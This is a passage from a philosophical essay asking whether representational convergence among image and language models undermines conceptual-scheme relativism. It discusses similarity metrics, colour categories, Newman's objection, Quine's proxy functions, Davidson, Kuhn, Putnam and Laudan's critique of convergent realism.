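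The differences were also predictable. Languages agreed more if their speakers had similar customs, lived closer together or shared more linguistic history, and together these factors explained about 36 per cent of the variation in agreement. Cultural similarity still predicted agreement after the researchers controlled for the other two factors. Thompson and colleagues conclude that the results fit neither view completely, but that the link with culture favours the relative one.

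The main results also held for film subtitles, so the differences are unlikely to come only from the topics people choose for Wikipedia. But the method measures associations, so a low score for "branch" doesn't mean that speakers of two languages disagree about which things are branches.

The pattern also depends on which relations researchers compare. In *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023) compared 35 languages using the distances between all words in a larger, random sample. Concrete words were more closely aligned across languages than abstract ones, an effect Thompson and colleagues had not found. Words for foods or body parts formed similar clusters in each language, but the relations between clusters varied much more. Image and language models can likewise group the same items together but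 differ in how those groups are arranged.

Lewis and colleagues also analysed English essays by 38,500 learners. Essays by people who shared a first language were more alike than essays by people who didn't. This "semantic accent" persisted in high-scoring essays, though it was about a fifth weaker. That drop is weak evidence for universalism, because learners who improve at English are probably converging on the habits of English speakers rather than on the structure of the world.

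In October 2026, Wang, Qin and Liu's *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge* extended the comparison to 81 languages and 196 basic concepts. Agreement was again higher for a group that included numbers, colours and words for time than for nature and motion, and closely related languages agreed more. But overall agreement was very low, with an average rank correlation of about 0.09 for one model and 0.07 for the other. Both models had learned many languages together and split words into pieces that different languages can share, and the researchers gave them each word without a surrounding sentence. Related languages often spell words alike, so some of the extra agreement between them may come from spelling.

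### Language models with no texts in common

Models that each learn only one language avoid this problem. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared nine such models with the same design but separate training texts. Their average CKA was 0.78 on translations of the same sentences and 0.17 when the researchers shuffled the sentences. For five larger models from different research groups, the averages were 0.71 and 0.18.

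The researchers then used paired sentences to find a rotation from one model's vectors to another's. On new sentences, the rotated vector was closest to the correct translation 89 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent without the rotation. Because this match used only a rotation, it is stronger evidence of shared structure than a match found with weighted sums.

They also tested whether one model could use another's vectors. They gave the German model a sentence about one country's capital and replaced its vectors for that country with the English model's rotated vectors for a different country. In 85 per cent of cases, this made the German model assign a higher probability to the second country's capital. The test counted any rise, even if the model did not give that capital as its answer. Random vectors had this effect about half the time, and the German model's own vectors had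 it 98 per cent of the time.

These results support the universal view better than any of the comparisons of word meanings. Similarity also rose steadily as the training data grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. But the CKA was 0.82 for English and German and 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic, and difference in syntax was the strongest predictor of lower similarity. An increase in average similarity doesn't show whether this gap between close and distant languages will eventually disappear.

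The test sentences also favour agreement because every one has a translation, whereas Kuhn's pluralist is interested in what translators have to compromise on. The same limitation applies to *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (Zada, Nastase and colleagues, 2025), which analysed existing brain scans of people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, French or Chinese. A formula that predicted English listeners' brain activity from an English model also worked, slightly less well, for people who heard the story in the other languages. This suggests that all three groups represented much of the story alike, though the study deliberately used the same story for each group.

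*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains how models can become more similar without ever matching completely. The researchers created pairs of artificial languages whose sentences develop in four steps, from an abstract symbol down to individual "words". The languages in each pair shared the rules for the upper steps but not the lower ones. Even a perfect predictor needs the lower rules to choose the next word, so it has to keep some information specific to its language. Networks trained on these languages were most similar in their middle layers, and their similarity increased when the languages shared more rules and when the networks had more training data.

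If real languages work like this, more capable models would share more of the abstract structure but keep their surface differences. But the theory can't show that real languages share their abstract levels, because Doshi and colleagues built that sharing into the artificial languages. A scheme pluralist would locate the important differences at the abstract levels.

### Could one model contain every perspective?

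Universalists can reply that many of these differences come from narrow tasks or too little data. For example, a network trained only on aerial images would not learn the outlines of dogs. Universalists can also argue that a large enough model would contain every perspective, recognising dogs by shape, fields by texture and diseased tissue by colour.

Bosch and colleagues expect systematic differences to remain even with much more data and capacity. They write that a bee with a bigger brain and more experience would still not have human representations, because its other constraints would stay the same. They allow that one enormous model might combine all Umwelten, but predict that it would need some way to select the relevant one, so only parts of the model would resemble any particular animal or person. They add that neither scenario helps explain the differences between actual species.

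Extra capacity might not be enough to make representations converge. Suppose a bee and a deer can each remember one fact about a flower. The bee remembers whether it has nectar, and the deer remembers whether it is poisonous to deer. With room for two facts, they might both remember the same pair. But if remembering a fact takes one unit of energy, and knowing whether the flower poisons deer gains the bee only a tenth of a unit, the bee still does better without that fact.

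This argument is less convincing for general-purpose AI models than for bees. Engineers train these models to predict almost anything that people write or photograph and give them a great deal of capacity, so nearly any fact that improves prediction is worth storing. The models are therefore less likely than bees to leave out information that other systems store, although human data still limit what they can learn.

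A model with every perspective would refute pluralism only if those perspectives were compatible. Most of the useful differences described here seem compatible. A single system could represent ultraviolet patterns as well as red ones, and use texture where it is a better guide than shape. But if two perspectives sorted the same things into rival kinds, as Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomers sorted the planets, the model would have to switch between them. It would then have two conceptual schemes, like Kuhn's historian, who can use both vocabularies but cannot merge them.

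## Is a shared similarity structure a shared conceptual scheme?

Even if all capable models placed every pair of inputs at exactly the same distance, concluding that they have a single conceptual scheme would still require the second step of the argument, that models with similar enough representations share a scheme. But identical distances may not determine where one kind ends and the next begins, or what the vectors are about.

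### Four items on a line

Suppose a model places four items at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line. Someone could sort them as {1, 2} and {3, 4}, or as {1}, {2, 3} and {4}. The distances are the same either way, so two models could sort the items differently and still score perfectly on neighbour overlap, CKA and RSA. The kinds {1, 2} and {2, 3} overlap, but neither contains the other, as with Kuhn's two kinds of planet.

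*Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (2026) lists thirteen operations that a mathematical theory of concepts should handle, and treats judging similarity, grouping things and drawing boundaries between them as separate operations. Similarity scores test only the first of these three.

### One range of colours, many vocabularies

Colour words are a real example. Each language divides the continuous range of colours people see among a fairly small number of basic words. *Comparing Distributions of Color Words* points out that English has one main word for blue, while Italian has *azzurro* and *blu*. This is only a difference in detail, like the sailor's two kinds of boat.

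In Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, one color category covers most of what English speakers call green and blue, while another covers parts of green, yellow and orange (Jraissati and Douven 2017, *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?*). The English category "green" therefore overlaps with both Berinmo categories without containing either, even though Berinmo and English speakers presumably have much the same eyes.

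In 1969, Brent Berlin and Paul Kay argued that languages differ less than such examples suggest. They proposed that there are eleven basic colour categories and that languages acquire words for them in a fixed order, beginning with black and white and then red. Languages with the same number of basic colour words should therefore divide colours similarly, though Berlin and Kay allowed a few exceptions. The World Color Survey later collected colour names from about 110 more languages and found clear regularities of this kind.

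Terry Regier, Kay and Naveen Khetarpal tried to explain these regularities in 2007. They scored each way of sorting 330 colour samples by

W = Σ sim(x, y) for pairs in the same category + Σ (1 − sim(x, y)) for pairs in different categories

where sim(x, y) = exp(−0.001 × distance²). Two samples 10 units apart have a similarity of 0.90, and two samples 50 units apart have a similarity of 0.08. A sorting gets a high score if it keeps similar colours together and different colours apart. For three to six categories, the best sortings looked much like those of real languages. This is good evidence that similarity limits how people divide colours.

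But similarity leaves people some choice of categories. The best score rose from about 39,800 for three categories to about 47,100 for six, so it gave no reason to stop at a particular number within this range. Quite different sortings into the same number of categories could also score almost equally well. When Jraissati and Douven searched for the best three categories, they often found black, white and yellow-green, which scored only slightly lower than black, white and red. On the four-item line, {1}, {2, 3}, {4} and {1, 2}, {3}, {4} score exactly the same.

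Jraissati and Douven then tried eleven categories, the number in English and French, and compared the result with how French speakers name the samples. The high-scoring sorting had no category for red. It divided the colours that the French call *rouge* between orange and dark purple, and had separate categories for cyan and teal, which French lacks. The results for seven to ten categories were mixed. Jraissati and Douven conclude that other factors must also influence how people divide colours once they use many categories.

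The words people use may also affect how similar colours seem to them. *Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing and the culture-fairness of visuo-spatial intelligence tests* reviews evidence that having separate words for two colours exaggerates the felt distance between them. *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* describes memory tests in which people briefly saw a colour and then had to pick it out from a pair. English speakers did better when the pair crossed the English boundary between green and blue, and Berinmo speakers did better when it crossed a Berinmo boundary. People may have remembered the word, so these tests don't show that the colours looked different to them. But the results make colour an imperfect example of categories differing while the distances between colours stay the same.

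Two models, like two languages, can share a similarity structure and still draw category boundaries in different places. An image model and a language model might both place turquoise halfway between green and blue, while the later layers of one treat it as green and those of the other treat it as blue.

### Concepts that don't rest on similarity

Some concepts may not depend on similarity. *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts* (Otsuka, 2026) distinguishes four approaches to concepts in philosophy, psychology and machine learning.

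| Approach | What a concept is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Abstractionism | A set of defining properties within a hierarchy | Humans as rational animals |
| Similarity | A cluster of things that resemble one another | Games |
| Functional | A rule relating a thing's features | Healthy food, defined by its nutrients |
| Invariance | What stays the same as appearances change | A face seen from several angles |

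The similarity approach accounts well for some facts about human thinking, such as why people take longer to classify an eel as a fish than to classify a trout as one. This is hard to explain if both simply meet the same definition. But a distance is the same in both directions, so the distance between "dog" and "mammal" can't show that all dogs are mammals but not all mammals are dogs. Otsuka describes attempts to solve this by representing words as boxes instead of points, so that the box for "mammal" can contain the box for "dog".

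Two people could agree on how similar all foods are to one another but disagree about which are healthy, because one blames fat for illness and the other blames sugar. Their similarity judgments need not reflect this difference in their theories of nutrition.

The psychologist Hampton likewise suggests that similarity may underlie many everyday concepts but not necessarily abstract, logical or natural-kind concepts. This is a problem for the second step because some of the pluralists' best examples are natural kinds, such as planets. Copernicus reclassified the Earth as a planet because of a theory about how it moves, not because he had found it to be more similar to the other planets.

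### Structure without labels

A similarity structure may also leave open which things it describes. Suppose a model places the four seasons at the corners of a square, in order. If we turn the square by 90 degrees, spring moves to summer's corner, summer to autumn's, and so on, but the distances between the seasons stay the same. Someone who saw only four unlabelled points couldn't tell which was spring. Of the 24 ways to assign the seasons to the corners, eight give these same distances.

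The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general problem in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued the year before that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning how things are related, and nothing else about the things or the relations. Newman replied, as Demopoulos and Friedman explain in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, that any collection of things has any given structure as long as it contains the right number of things.

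For example, take a spoon, a shoe, the Moon and Paris. We can call the spoon a "neighbour" of the shoe, the shoe of the Moon, the Moon of Paris, and Paris of the spoon. These four things then have the same cyclic structure as the seasons. So if we knew only that some relation gives the world this structure, we could infer only how many things there are.

Russell could object that only real relations count, and that this one is just a list of pairs. Newman answered that we can always match such a list to a real relation. If one thing is linked to three others, for example, we can label it with a Roman letter and the others with Greek letters. The linked things then have labels from different alphabets, which is a real relation. Russell might say that this relation isn't important, but Demopoulos and Friedman argue that his theory gives no way to say which relations are important, because it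 lets us know only their structure.

Newman's objection would defeat a claim that models and the world share some structure, if the claim didn't specify which relation they share. Huh and colleagues do specify it, as how often events occur near each other, so whether a model has captured it is a real question. They say much less about what the events are.

Philosophers still disagree about how much Newman's objection damages Russell's view. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes two readings of that view. On the first, we know only that there are some relations with a certain pattern, which amounts to knowing how many things there are. On the second, we know a particular structure but not what the things in it are, which is far from trivial. In *Is Structure Not Enough?*, Votsis suggests that knowledge of structure may be the most we can hope for. If so,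 it would be unreasonable to demand that two models share more than structure.

### When "London" means Mount Everest

Votsis draws on Quine, who developed a related argument about language using a *proxy function*, which gives each object a single replacement that no other object shares. In *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, Reynolds (1994) discusses a function that replaces London with Mount Everest, Everest with the Moon, and the Moon with London, and leaves everything else as it is.

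We then reinterpret the language to match. "London" now refers to Everest, and "is foggy" now applies to whatever replaces a foggy thing. If London is foggy, Everest replaces a foggy thing, so "London is foggy" is still true. Quine held that this works for every sentence, and that the sentences also keep their links to experience and to one another. He concluded that the evidence for what people mean can't settle what their words refer to.

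Reynolds objects that the two interpretations don't have the same links to experience. Someone who came to believe that Everest doesn't exist would still accept that London is foggy, but not that Everest replaces a foggy thing. Nimtz (2005), in *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy*, points out that the argument also assumes that only people's observable use of language determines reference. If the causes of our words matter too, London is a better candidate than Everest for the referent of "London", because London causes most of our talk about London.

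Even if Quine is right, his argument gives little support to scheme pluralism. Anyone who knows the proxy function can convert either interpretation into the other, so the two are not incommensurable, even though they differ in what the words refer to.

### What pairing the inputs settles

A defender of the second step can reply that the points researchers compare are labelled. Researchers give both models the same photograph, or give one a photograph and the other its caption, so they know which vector in one model corresponds to which vector in the other.

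The labels may not even be necessary. Ramidi and Scharp describe work by Roads and Love, who propose that each concept has a unique "signature", the pattern of its similarities to other concepts. Roads and Love found that matching concepts across images, sounds and text became easier as the number of concepts grew. Additional concepts can rule out mistaken matches, much as an irregular shape with a thousand corners usually fits onto itself in only one way, while a square fits in eight.

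This is a good reply to the problem of the square, but it only connects vectors to inputs and doesn't show what in an input a vector represents. If two models place a photograph of a spaniel on a lawn close to other photographs of spaniels on lawns, both might be representing spaniels, pets or gardens. Pairing the photograph with a caption doesn't decide between these, because the caption may mention all of them.

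### A horse in poor light

Landau and Keren trace this difficulty to the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a network enters a certain internal state when it receives a picture of a dog, and sometimes when it receives a picture of a horse in poor light. We could say the state represents dogs and the horse causes an error. But we could also say the state represents anything that is either a dog or a horse in poor light, in which case the network has made no error. Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*. Knowing which pictures cause the state doesn't solve it, because both interpretations fit the same pictures.

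Suppose that two networks both place a poorly lit horse among the dogs and agree on the distance between every pair of inputs. One might have the concept of a dog and be making a mistake, while the other has a concept that covers both dogs and poorly lit horses and is making no mistake. The two networks would then have different concepts but the same similarity structure.

One popular answer is that what a state represents depends on its function. Ruth Millikan and other defenders of *teleosemantics* hold that evolution gives a state its function, so that a frog's visual state might represent flies because responding to flies helped its ancestors to survive. Networks have no such ancestors, but Landau and Keren draw on Nicholas Shea's view that learning from success and failure can also give a state its function. If training penalises a network for naming a horse "dog", we have a reason to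 count "dog" as an error when the network is shown a horse in poor light.

This answer creates another problem for the second step, because image models and language models learn to do different things. One vector may help an image model fill in a hidden patch of fur, while another helps a language model predict the word "barked". The two vectors have different functions even if they have the same neighbours, so on this view they may represent different things. Landau and Keren ask whether it makes sense to assess what a representation is about without considering a task. They recommend studying which parts of a network use a representation, and for what.

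Some experiments already provide this kind of evidence. The German model that Zhou and colleagues tested could usually use an English model's vectors for countries in roughly the same way the English model did. That is better evidence of shared content than a match between distances.

Landau and Keren also suggest that the inflated similarity scores that Gröger and colleagues corrected show the practical effects of the disjunction problem. This seems mistaken, because Gröger and colleagues were correcting for chance agreement, and the horse in poor light would pose the same problem even if two models agreed perfectly and none of their agreement were due to chance.

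### Grue

Goodman's word "grue" extends the problem to untested things. It applies to green things observed before 2050 and to blue things not observed before then. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so two models could agree on every existing photograph even if one had the concept "green" and the other had "grue". The difference might show only when they classified emeralds first observed in 2050 or later.

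Ramidi and Scharp conclude from the example that shared concepts need not be fundamental. That conclusion doesn't count against a shared scheme, because if all capable models used "grue", they would still have a concept in common.

"Grue" is a problem for the second step only if models with the same similarity structure would extend the term to new cases differently. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, whose view Otsuka discusses, argued that "grue" is not a natural concept because it covers separate patches of the space in which we represent things. If two models have the same space, a rule against such concepts will exclude the same ones in both. But for the rule to apply to "grue", the time of observation would have to be one of the space's dimensions, and nobody tests for that when comparing photographs.

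### Agreement in use

*Reality and Practice* interprets convergence as agreement in human use. It follows Wittgenstein in treating categories as useful groupings held together by family resemblance. Each member of a category resembles some of the others, but there may be no feature that all of them share. On this reading, the structure that models share is a snapshot of human practices, which change over time.

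For example, astronomers changed the definition of "planet" in 2006, and Pluto stopped counting as one. Nothing about Pluto had changed, and people kept mentioning it together with Neptune and the outer solar system. A model trained on texts from before 2006 and one trained on later texts might therefore give Pluto many of the same neighbours but classify it differently.

This reading makes the second step more plausible in one respect. If having a concept consists in using words and pictures in a certain way, then models that use them in that way share the concept. However, similarity scores measure only part of this use. They reflect which things people mention or picture together, but not necessarily what people infer from calling something a planet.

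### If concepts are regions or directions

A defender of the second step could reject the assumption behind most of these objections, that a concept is more than a place in a similarity structure. Perhaps the concept of a dog just is a region of the space, and the concept of size is a direction in it. Two models with the same structure would then have the same regions and directions available.

Some evidence supports this view. *Peeking inside AI brains machines learn like us* (Jensen, 2025) describes research by Tetkova and colleagues on *convex* regions, which contain everything between any two of their members. The researchers found that networks form convex regions for concepts even when they learn without labels, and that networks with more convex regions later learn specialised tasks better. Directions can also carry meaning. In some language models, subtracting the vector for "male"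 from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "female" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

The philosophers Clatterbuck and Gentry argue that learners can acquire radically new concepts by transforming the space in which they represent features, which produces new similarity structures. They don't claim that conceptual change always requires a new similarity structure, so their argument leaves open whether models that share one could still have deep conceptual differences.

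The best argument for the second step doesn't depend on concepts being regions. If two models have exactly the same kernel, their vectors for the tested items are the same apart from a rotation or reflection. Applying that rotation or reflection to any boundary one model uses to sort the items gives a boundary the other model could use to sort them the same way.

The models might still draw different boundaries, but each could learn the other's. An English speaker can likewise learn which colour samples a Berinmo word covers, even though no English word covers the same ones. This allows a modest pluralism, in which thinkers use different categories but can explain them to one another, and leaves little room for total incommensurability, at least among concepts that depend on similarity.

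A shared structure sometimes determines the boundaries as well. Few things are halfway between a cat and a truck, so almost any sensible sorting separates them. The four items on the line are harder to divide because they are evenly spaced. Of the 15 ways to sort them, eight use only convex groups, including both sortings described earlier. Requiring concepts to be convex therefore narrows the choice but doesn't settle it.

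When the similarities among inputs allow more than one way to draw category boundaries, models that draw them differently may eventually place the inputs at different distances from one another. For example, a contrastive learner that treats two inputs as a matching pair moves their vectors closer together. The memory tests with English and Berinmo speakers suggest that something similar may happen in people. If categories affect distances in this way, close agreement on distances would be some evidence that models also draw the same boundaries.

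### How closely would models have to agree?

We can calculate how close the agreement would have to be in a simple case. Suppose that two models have the same *prototypes*, or typical examples, and assign each item to the nearest one. The second model's distances may differ from the first model's by up to a fraction ε in either direction. If an item is at distance a from its nearest prototype and b from the next nearest, both models are certain to put it in the same category only if

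b / a > (1 + ε) / (1 − ε)

If the models' distances differ by up to 10 per cent, they are certain to classify an item the same way only if the next prototype is at least 22 per cent farther away than the nearest. On a line between two prototypes, they could disagree about items in the middle tenth. If distances differ by up to 50 per cent, they could disagree about the middle half. In either case, neither model would classify a spaniel as a truck, but one could easily classify turquoise as green and the other as blue. In spaces with hundreds of dimensions, an item is often almost as far from its nearest prototype as from the next, so the models' distances would have to agree even more closely.

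An average similarity score can hide the disagreements that matter most. Suppose three items out of 1,000, such as the Sun, the Moon and the Earth, have completely different neighbours in two models that otherwise agree. With k = 10, the average neighbour overlap would still be about 0.99. Researchers would therefore have to test the items that rival schemes would classify differently. They would also have to test unusual cases, such as horses in poor light, and check whether the models use their representations in the same way.

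Image and language models are far from this standard, because in a large collection they share broad neighbourhoods but rarely the nearest neighbours. Language models trained on different languages come closer, since a rotation can usually match a sentence in one to its translation in the other. But the sentences in that test mostly differed in subject, so a rotation could match them all even if the two models put the boundary between green and blue in different places.

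## Which kinds of scheme relativism could convergence count against?

If future models met this standard, they would agree on the distances between items, on the boundaries between kinds, and on how to use both, even for items that rival schemes would classify differently. Relativists disagree about what varies from one scheme to another, so only some of them would then have to give up their view. Davidson thought no experiment was necessary because the idea of different schemes made no sense.

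### Rejecting plural schemes without an experiment

Davidson ties schemes to languages, so that two speakers have different schemes only if their languages resist translation into each other. He takes the extreme case first, a language of which we could translate no significant part, and argues roughly as follows:

1. To credit the speakers of such a language with a scheme, we need some way to recognise it as a language without translating it.
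2. Philosophers usually say that a language expresses a scheme if it organises or fits something, either the world or experience.
3. Organising makes sense only for a collection. Someone can organise the shoes and shirts in a closet, but not the closet itself. A language that organises a collection has to pick out its members, and would then be much like our own.
4. Fitting all possible evidence is the same as being true. An alien scheme would therefore be "largely true but not translatable".
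5. We do not understand truth, as applied to a language, independently of translation. For example, a theory of truth for German should tell us that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, and the second half of that sentence translates the first.

The phrase "true but not translatable" would then describe nothing that we could ever identify.

The claim about truth and translation seems the weakest part of Davidson's argument. Nobody can read Linear A, a script from Bronze Age Crete, yet we can reasonably think that some of its tablets contain true records of stored farm produce. Davidson could answer that anyone who thinks so already assumes the tablets are translatable in principle. Still, the example shows that we can have good reason to call something a language long before we can translate it.

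Davidson also considers a chain of translations in which we might translate Saturnian, and the Saturnians might translate Plutonian, but nobody could translate Plutonian into English. He replies that we would have to know that the Saturnians were translating, and for that we would rely on our own translations of what they told us. With a chain of AI models, we would have other evidence. Engineers could check, without knowing what the vectors meant, whether each model's version of the previous model's vectors preserved the distances between items or helped the model answer questions correctly.

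Davidson has a different argument about partial failures of translation. If a friend with good eyesight sees a ketch and calls it a yawl, he probably uses the word differently and isn't mistaken about the boat. An interpreter of an unfamiliar language has to choose between these two explanations for every sentence, and can't begin without assuming that the speakers are right about most things. This assumption is known as the *principle of charity*. Some disagreements will remain, but no evidence can force us to attribute them to different concepts instead of different beliefs. For example, Ptolemaic astronomers who said that the Sun was a planet may have had a false belief about planets, or a true belief involving another concept.

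This does less damage to pluralism than Davidson thought. Even if nothing settles whether the two groups of astronomers differed in concepts or in beliefs, they sorted the same bodies in overlapping ways, as their lists of planets show. But if Davidson's arguments succeed, they rule out plural schemes for every machine that has a language, so research on convergence can matter only if they fail.

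### Did Davidson attack the right notion?

Wang (2009) argues in *On Davidson's Refutation of Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism* that Davidson refuted only one notion of a scheme, which Wang associates with Quine. On that notion, a scheme is a language together with the sentences its speakers hold true, and people change schemes when they come to accept many sentences they used to reject. Wang thinks a scheme is more like a classification that determines which sentences can be true or false at all.

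Wang's main example is the claim in traditional Chinese medicine that excess yin in the spleen makes it painful. According to Wang, a doctor trained only in Western medicine would not know what this claim asserted, so for her it would be neither true nor false. Wang says the same of Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomy. If Wang is right, Davidson can't define an alien scheme as one that is largely true, because many of its central sentences have no truth value for an outsider.

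The medical example is not very convincing. The doctor might well say the claim is false because there is no such thing as an excess of yin, just as most people would say it is false that a witch's spell caused an illness. She could also learn how practitioners diagnose an excess of yin and check whether patients with that diagnosis have painful spleens.

Wang has a better reply to another part of Davidson's case. Davidson assumed that relativists need schemes to organise some raw material outside all schemes, such as bare sensation. Wang proposes that schemes organise ordinary experience of trees, rivers and other people. Such experience already involves concepts, including space, time and an object that persists over time. But people everywhere share these basic concepts because of their common evolution, so the experience can be common to all schemes without being neutral. Cultures and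 sciences then build different schemes on top of it.

The evidence from image and language models matters less for this kind of relativism than one might expect, because Wang would predict agreement about photographs of dogs and harbours, which belong to the shared lower layer. Evidence against Wang's relativism would have to come from the upper layer, for example if models trained separately on different medical traditions came to classify illnesses in the same way. Machines could also count against Wang's account of the lower layer. If a machine acquired the concept of a lasting object without human data or anything like human evolution, the concept would depend less on evolution than Wang supposes.

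### What a similarity test takes for granted

Davidson remarks that different points of view make sense only if there is a common coordinate system on which to plot them. Similarity tests start with something like such a system. Researchers give both models the same pictures, or pictures and captions that they have paired, and describe them all in one language. Even in the blind matching tests, where the search used no pairs, the researchers needed the correct pairs to score the answers.

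Defenders of schemes can reply that this gives Davidson's distinction between scheme and content a clear sense after all. The content is the list of numbers that enters the network, and the scheme is whatever the network does with it. This seems fair, but the content is not independent of all schemes, because researchers choose the photographs and describe them using their own concepts.

Many relativists accept that people with different schemes face a common world or common experience. If they also claim that those people's concepts have nothing in common, they should expect agreement no better than chance, and models already agree more than that. A score at chance level, however, would show only that two networks respond differently to pictures that we can describe, which would not establish total incommensurability. And if someone claims that two thinkers share no inputs, researchers cannot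 test the claim this way because they have nothing to compare.

### A few connected terms

Kuhn's mature view is much harder to test with an average. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, Kuhn (1983) recalls that he and Paul Feyerabend had claimed that when the meanings of scientific terms change, some terms of one theory cannot be defined in the words of the other. His examples are pairs such as "force" and "mass", or "element" and "compound". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* describes the result as a failure of translation between small groups of terms defined by reference to one another.

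As in the earlier example of the Sun, the Moon and the Earth, two models could disagree completely about such a group and still have a high average similarity score. Kuhn would expect a high score, since he thought that a learner needs the shared vocabulary to acquire the rest.

Full convergence would include these terms, so the models would not be examples of Kuhnian incommensurability. But this would not count against Kuhn's claim about the history of science. A large language model has learned from texts about both Ptolemy and Copernicus, and can presumably use "planet" in either astronomer's sense, like a historian who knows both vocabularies. Two such historians could agree about everything even if neither vocabulary could be translated into the other.

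A better test would compare a model trained only on texts from before Copernicus with one trained only on later astronomy. According to the encyclopedia, Kuhn thought some sentences of a new theory are nonsense in the older vocabulary, which complicates this test. The earlier model would still produce a vector for such a sentence, because a network produces one for any input, and the researchers would have to decide whether the vector meant anything.

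### Three objects or seven?

Hilary Putnam's kind of relativity doesn't depend on failures of translation. In *The Many Faces of Realism* (1987), he imagines a tiny world containing three individuals and asks how many objects it contains. The usual answer is three, but some logicians hold that any two or more objects add up to a further object, as the parts of a watch add up to a watch. They would count the three individuals, three pairs and one object made of all three, which makes seven. A world of n individuals contains 2ⁿ − 1 objects on this way of counting.

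Anyone can translate between the two descriptions.

| If only individuals count | If sums also count |
|---|---|
| There are three objects. | There are three objects that have no smaller parts. |
| There are seven ways to choose one or more objects. | There are seven objects. |
| A and B are both red. | The object made of A and B has only red smallest parts. |

Putnam took the example to show that the world alone does not settle how many objects there are, because "object" and "exists" have more than one legitimate use. A critic can reply that two descriptions that translate into each other so easily are one description in two notations, so there is nothing for truth to be relative to. The reply seems right about the facts of the tiny world, but it does not refute Putnam's point about the word "object". Davidson counts schemes as different only if translation between them fails, so by his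 test these two descriptions would not be different schemes.

Convergence would not bear on this relativity. Suppose a network represents a sum of individuals by adding their vectors. In toy model A, the inner product of "cat" and "truck" is −0.6 and that of "kitten" and "truck" is 0, so the inner product of "cat plus kitten" with "truck" is −0.6 + 0 = −0.6. The same calculation works for every sum, so two models with identical kernels for the three items will also have identical kernels for all seven, whether or not anyone counts the sums as objects.

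Putnam built a broader view, *internal realism*, on such considerations. Thompson (1991), in *Is Internal Realism a Philosophy of Scheme and Content?*, quotes Putnam's claim that it makes sense to ask what objects the world consists of only within a theory or description. But Putnam also accepted a principle of charity, and held that to interpret other people, we must attribute our own concepts to them, however much their ideas about things may differ from ours. Thompson argues that this commits Putnam to a single conceptual scheme shared by all persons. If Thompson is right, a machine that we could interpret as a person would have to share that scheme too, and convergence on one scheme would not count against Putnam's view.

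### Can a shared scheme fail to be correct?

Relativists about truth could accept that every capable thinker has the same scheme and still deny that the scheme describes the world as it is in itself. Thompson borrows the philosopher Ian Hacking's distinction between the claim that there is a fixed collection of objects and the claim that those objects are independent of minds. If minds could organise the world in only one way, everybody would recognise the same objects, but those objects might still depend on how minds work.

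Immanuel Kant held a view of this kind. He thought that certain concepts, such as cause, are built into human understanding and shape all our experience. As Wang notes, these concepts leave no room for alternative schemes, so Kant was not a relativist, but he denied that we know things as they are in themselves. Machines could be in a similar position if, for example, gradient descent always organised their representations in the same way, whatever the world was like.

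Still, if there is only one scheme, truth can't vary from scheme to scheme, and relativists would lose an important part of their view. They would be left with the claim that truth depends on the scheme, which is closer to Kant's view than to the idea that Ptolemy and Copernicus were both right in their own terms.

Pragmatists offer another reason to separate agreement from correctness. Bosch and colleagues contrast the realist view that a world model should mirror reality with the pragmatist view that it should be useful. A hunting tiger needs to know where its prey is and what it can do about it, but it doesn't need to simulate every particle. On the pragmatist view, image and language models are alike because they face overlapping demands, and systems with other demands could have different representations that are equally valid. Agreement would count against this view if it occurred among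 systems with very different demands, because pragmatists expect those systems to differ, but not if the systems had the same demands.

### From success to truth

Concluding that a shared scheme is also correct requires some version of *convergent realism*. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, describes it as a group of claims about the mature sciences. It holds that their theories are typically close to the truth, that later theories are closer than earlier ones, and that their terms refer to real things. It also holds that later theories preserve what was right in earlier ones, often as a special case, and explain why the earlier theories worked. Realists hold that the truth of these claims best explains why science succeeds, and Putnam once wrote that on any other view its success would be a miracle. The corresponding argument about machines is that capable models would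 not predict so well, or agree so much, unless their representations were roughly accurate.

Laudan objects that many successful theories were about things that do not exist. In the nineteenth century, physicists explained reflection, refraction and polarisation by waves in an invisible substance called the aether. Augustin-Jean Fresnel's version of the theory made the surprising prediction that a bright spot would appear at the centre of a disc's shadow, and experiments confirmed it. James Clerk Maxwell thought the aether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics, but physicists no longer believe in it. Laudan's other examples include the crystal spheres of ancient astronomy, the phlogiston theory of chemistry and the theory that heat is a fluid.

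A theory can also fail even though the things it describes exist. Atoms exist, but chemical atomism did so badly in the eighteenth century that most chemists abandoned it. Saying that successful theories are approximately true doesn't help either, unless someone explains what this means. Suppose that a theory counts as approximately true if most of its consequences are true, and that 900 of its 1,000 consequences are true. The first 50 that scientists test could still all be among the 100 false ones, so an approximately true theory might have failed every test so far.

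Realists usually reply that only some parts of a false theory produced its success, and that those parts were approximately true. Vickers (2013), in *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism*, develops this strategy and raises new historical problems for it. In Fresnel's case, later physicists dropped the aether but kept much of his wave mathematics. It is hard to identify the parts that produced a theory's success before a later theory reveals them. Laudan points out that if evidence supports only some parts of a theory, realists have less reason to believe its deepest claims.

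Researchers can remove or alter part of a network and see whether its predictions get worse, which nobody can do as directly to nineteenth-century physics. This might show which shared representations contribute to the models' success. It would not show that those representations are true, since nineteenth-century physicists might also have made worse predictions for a while without the concept of the aether.

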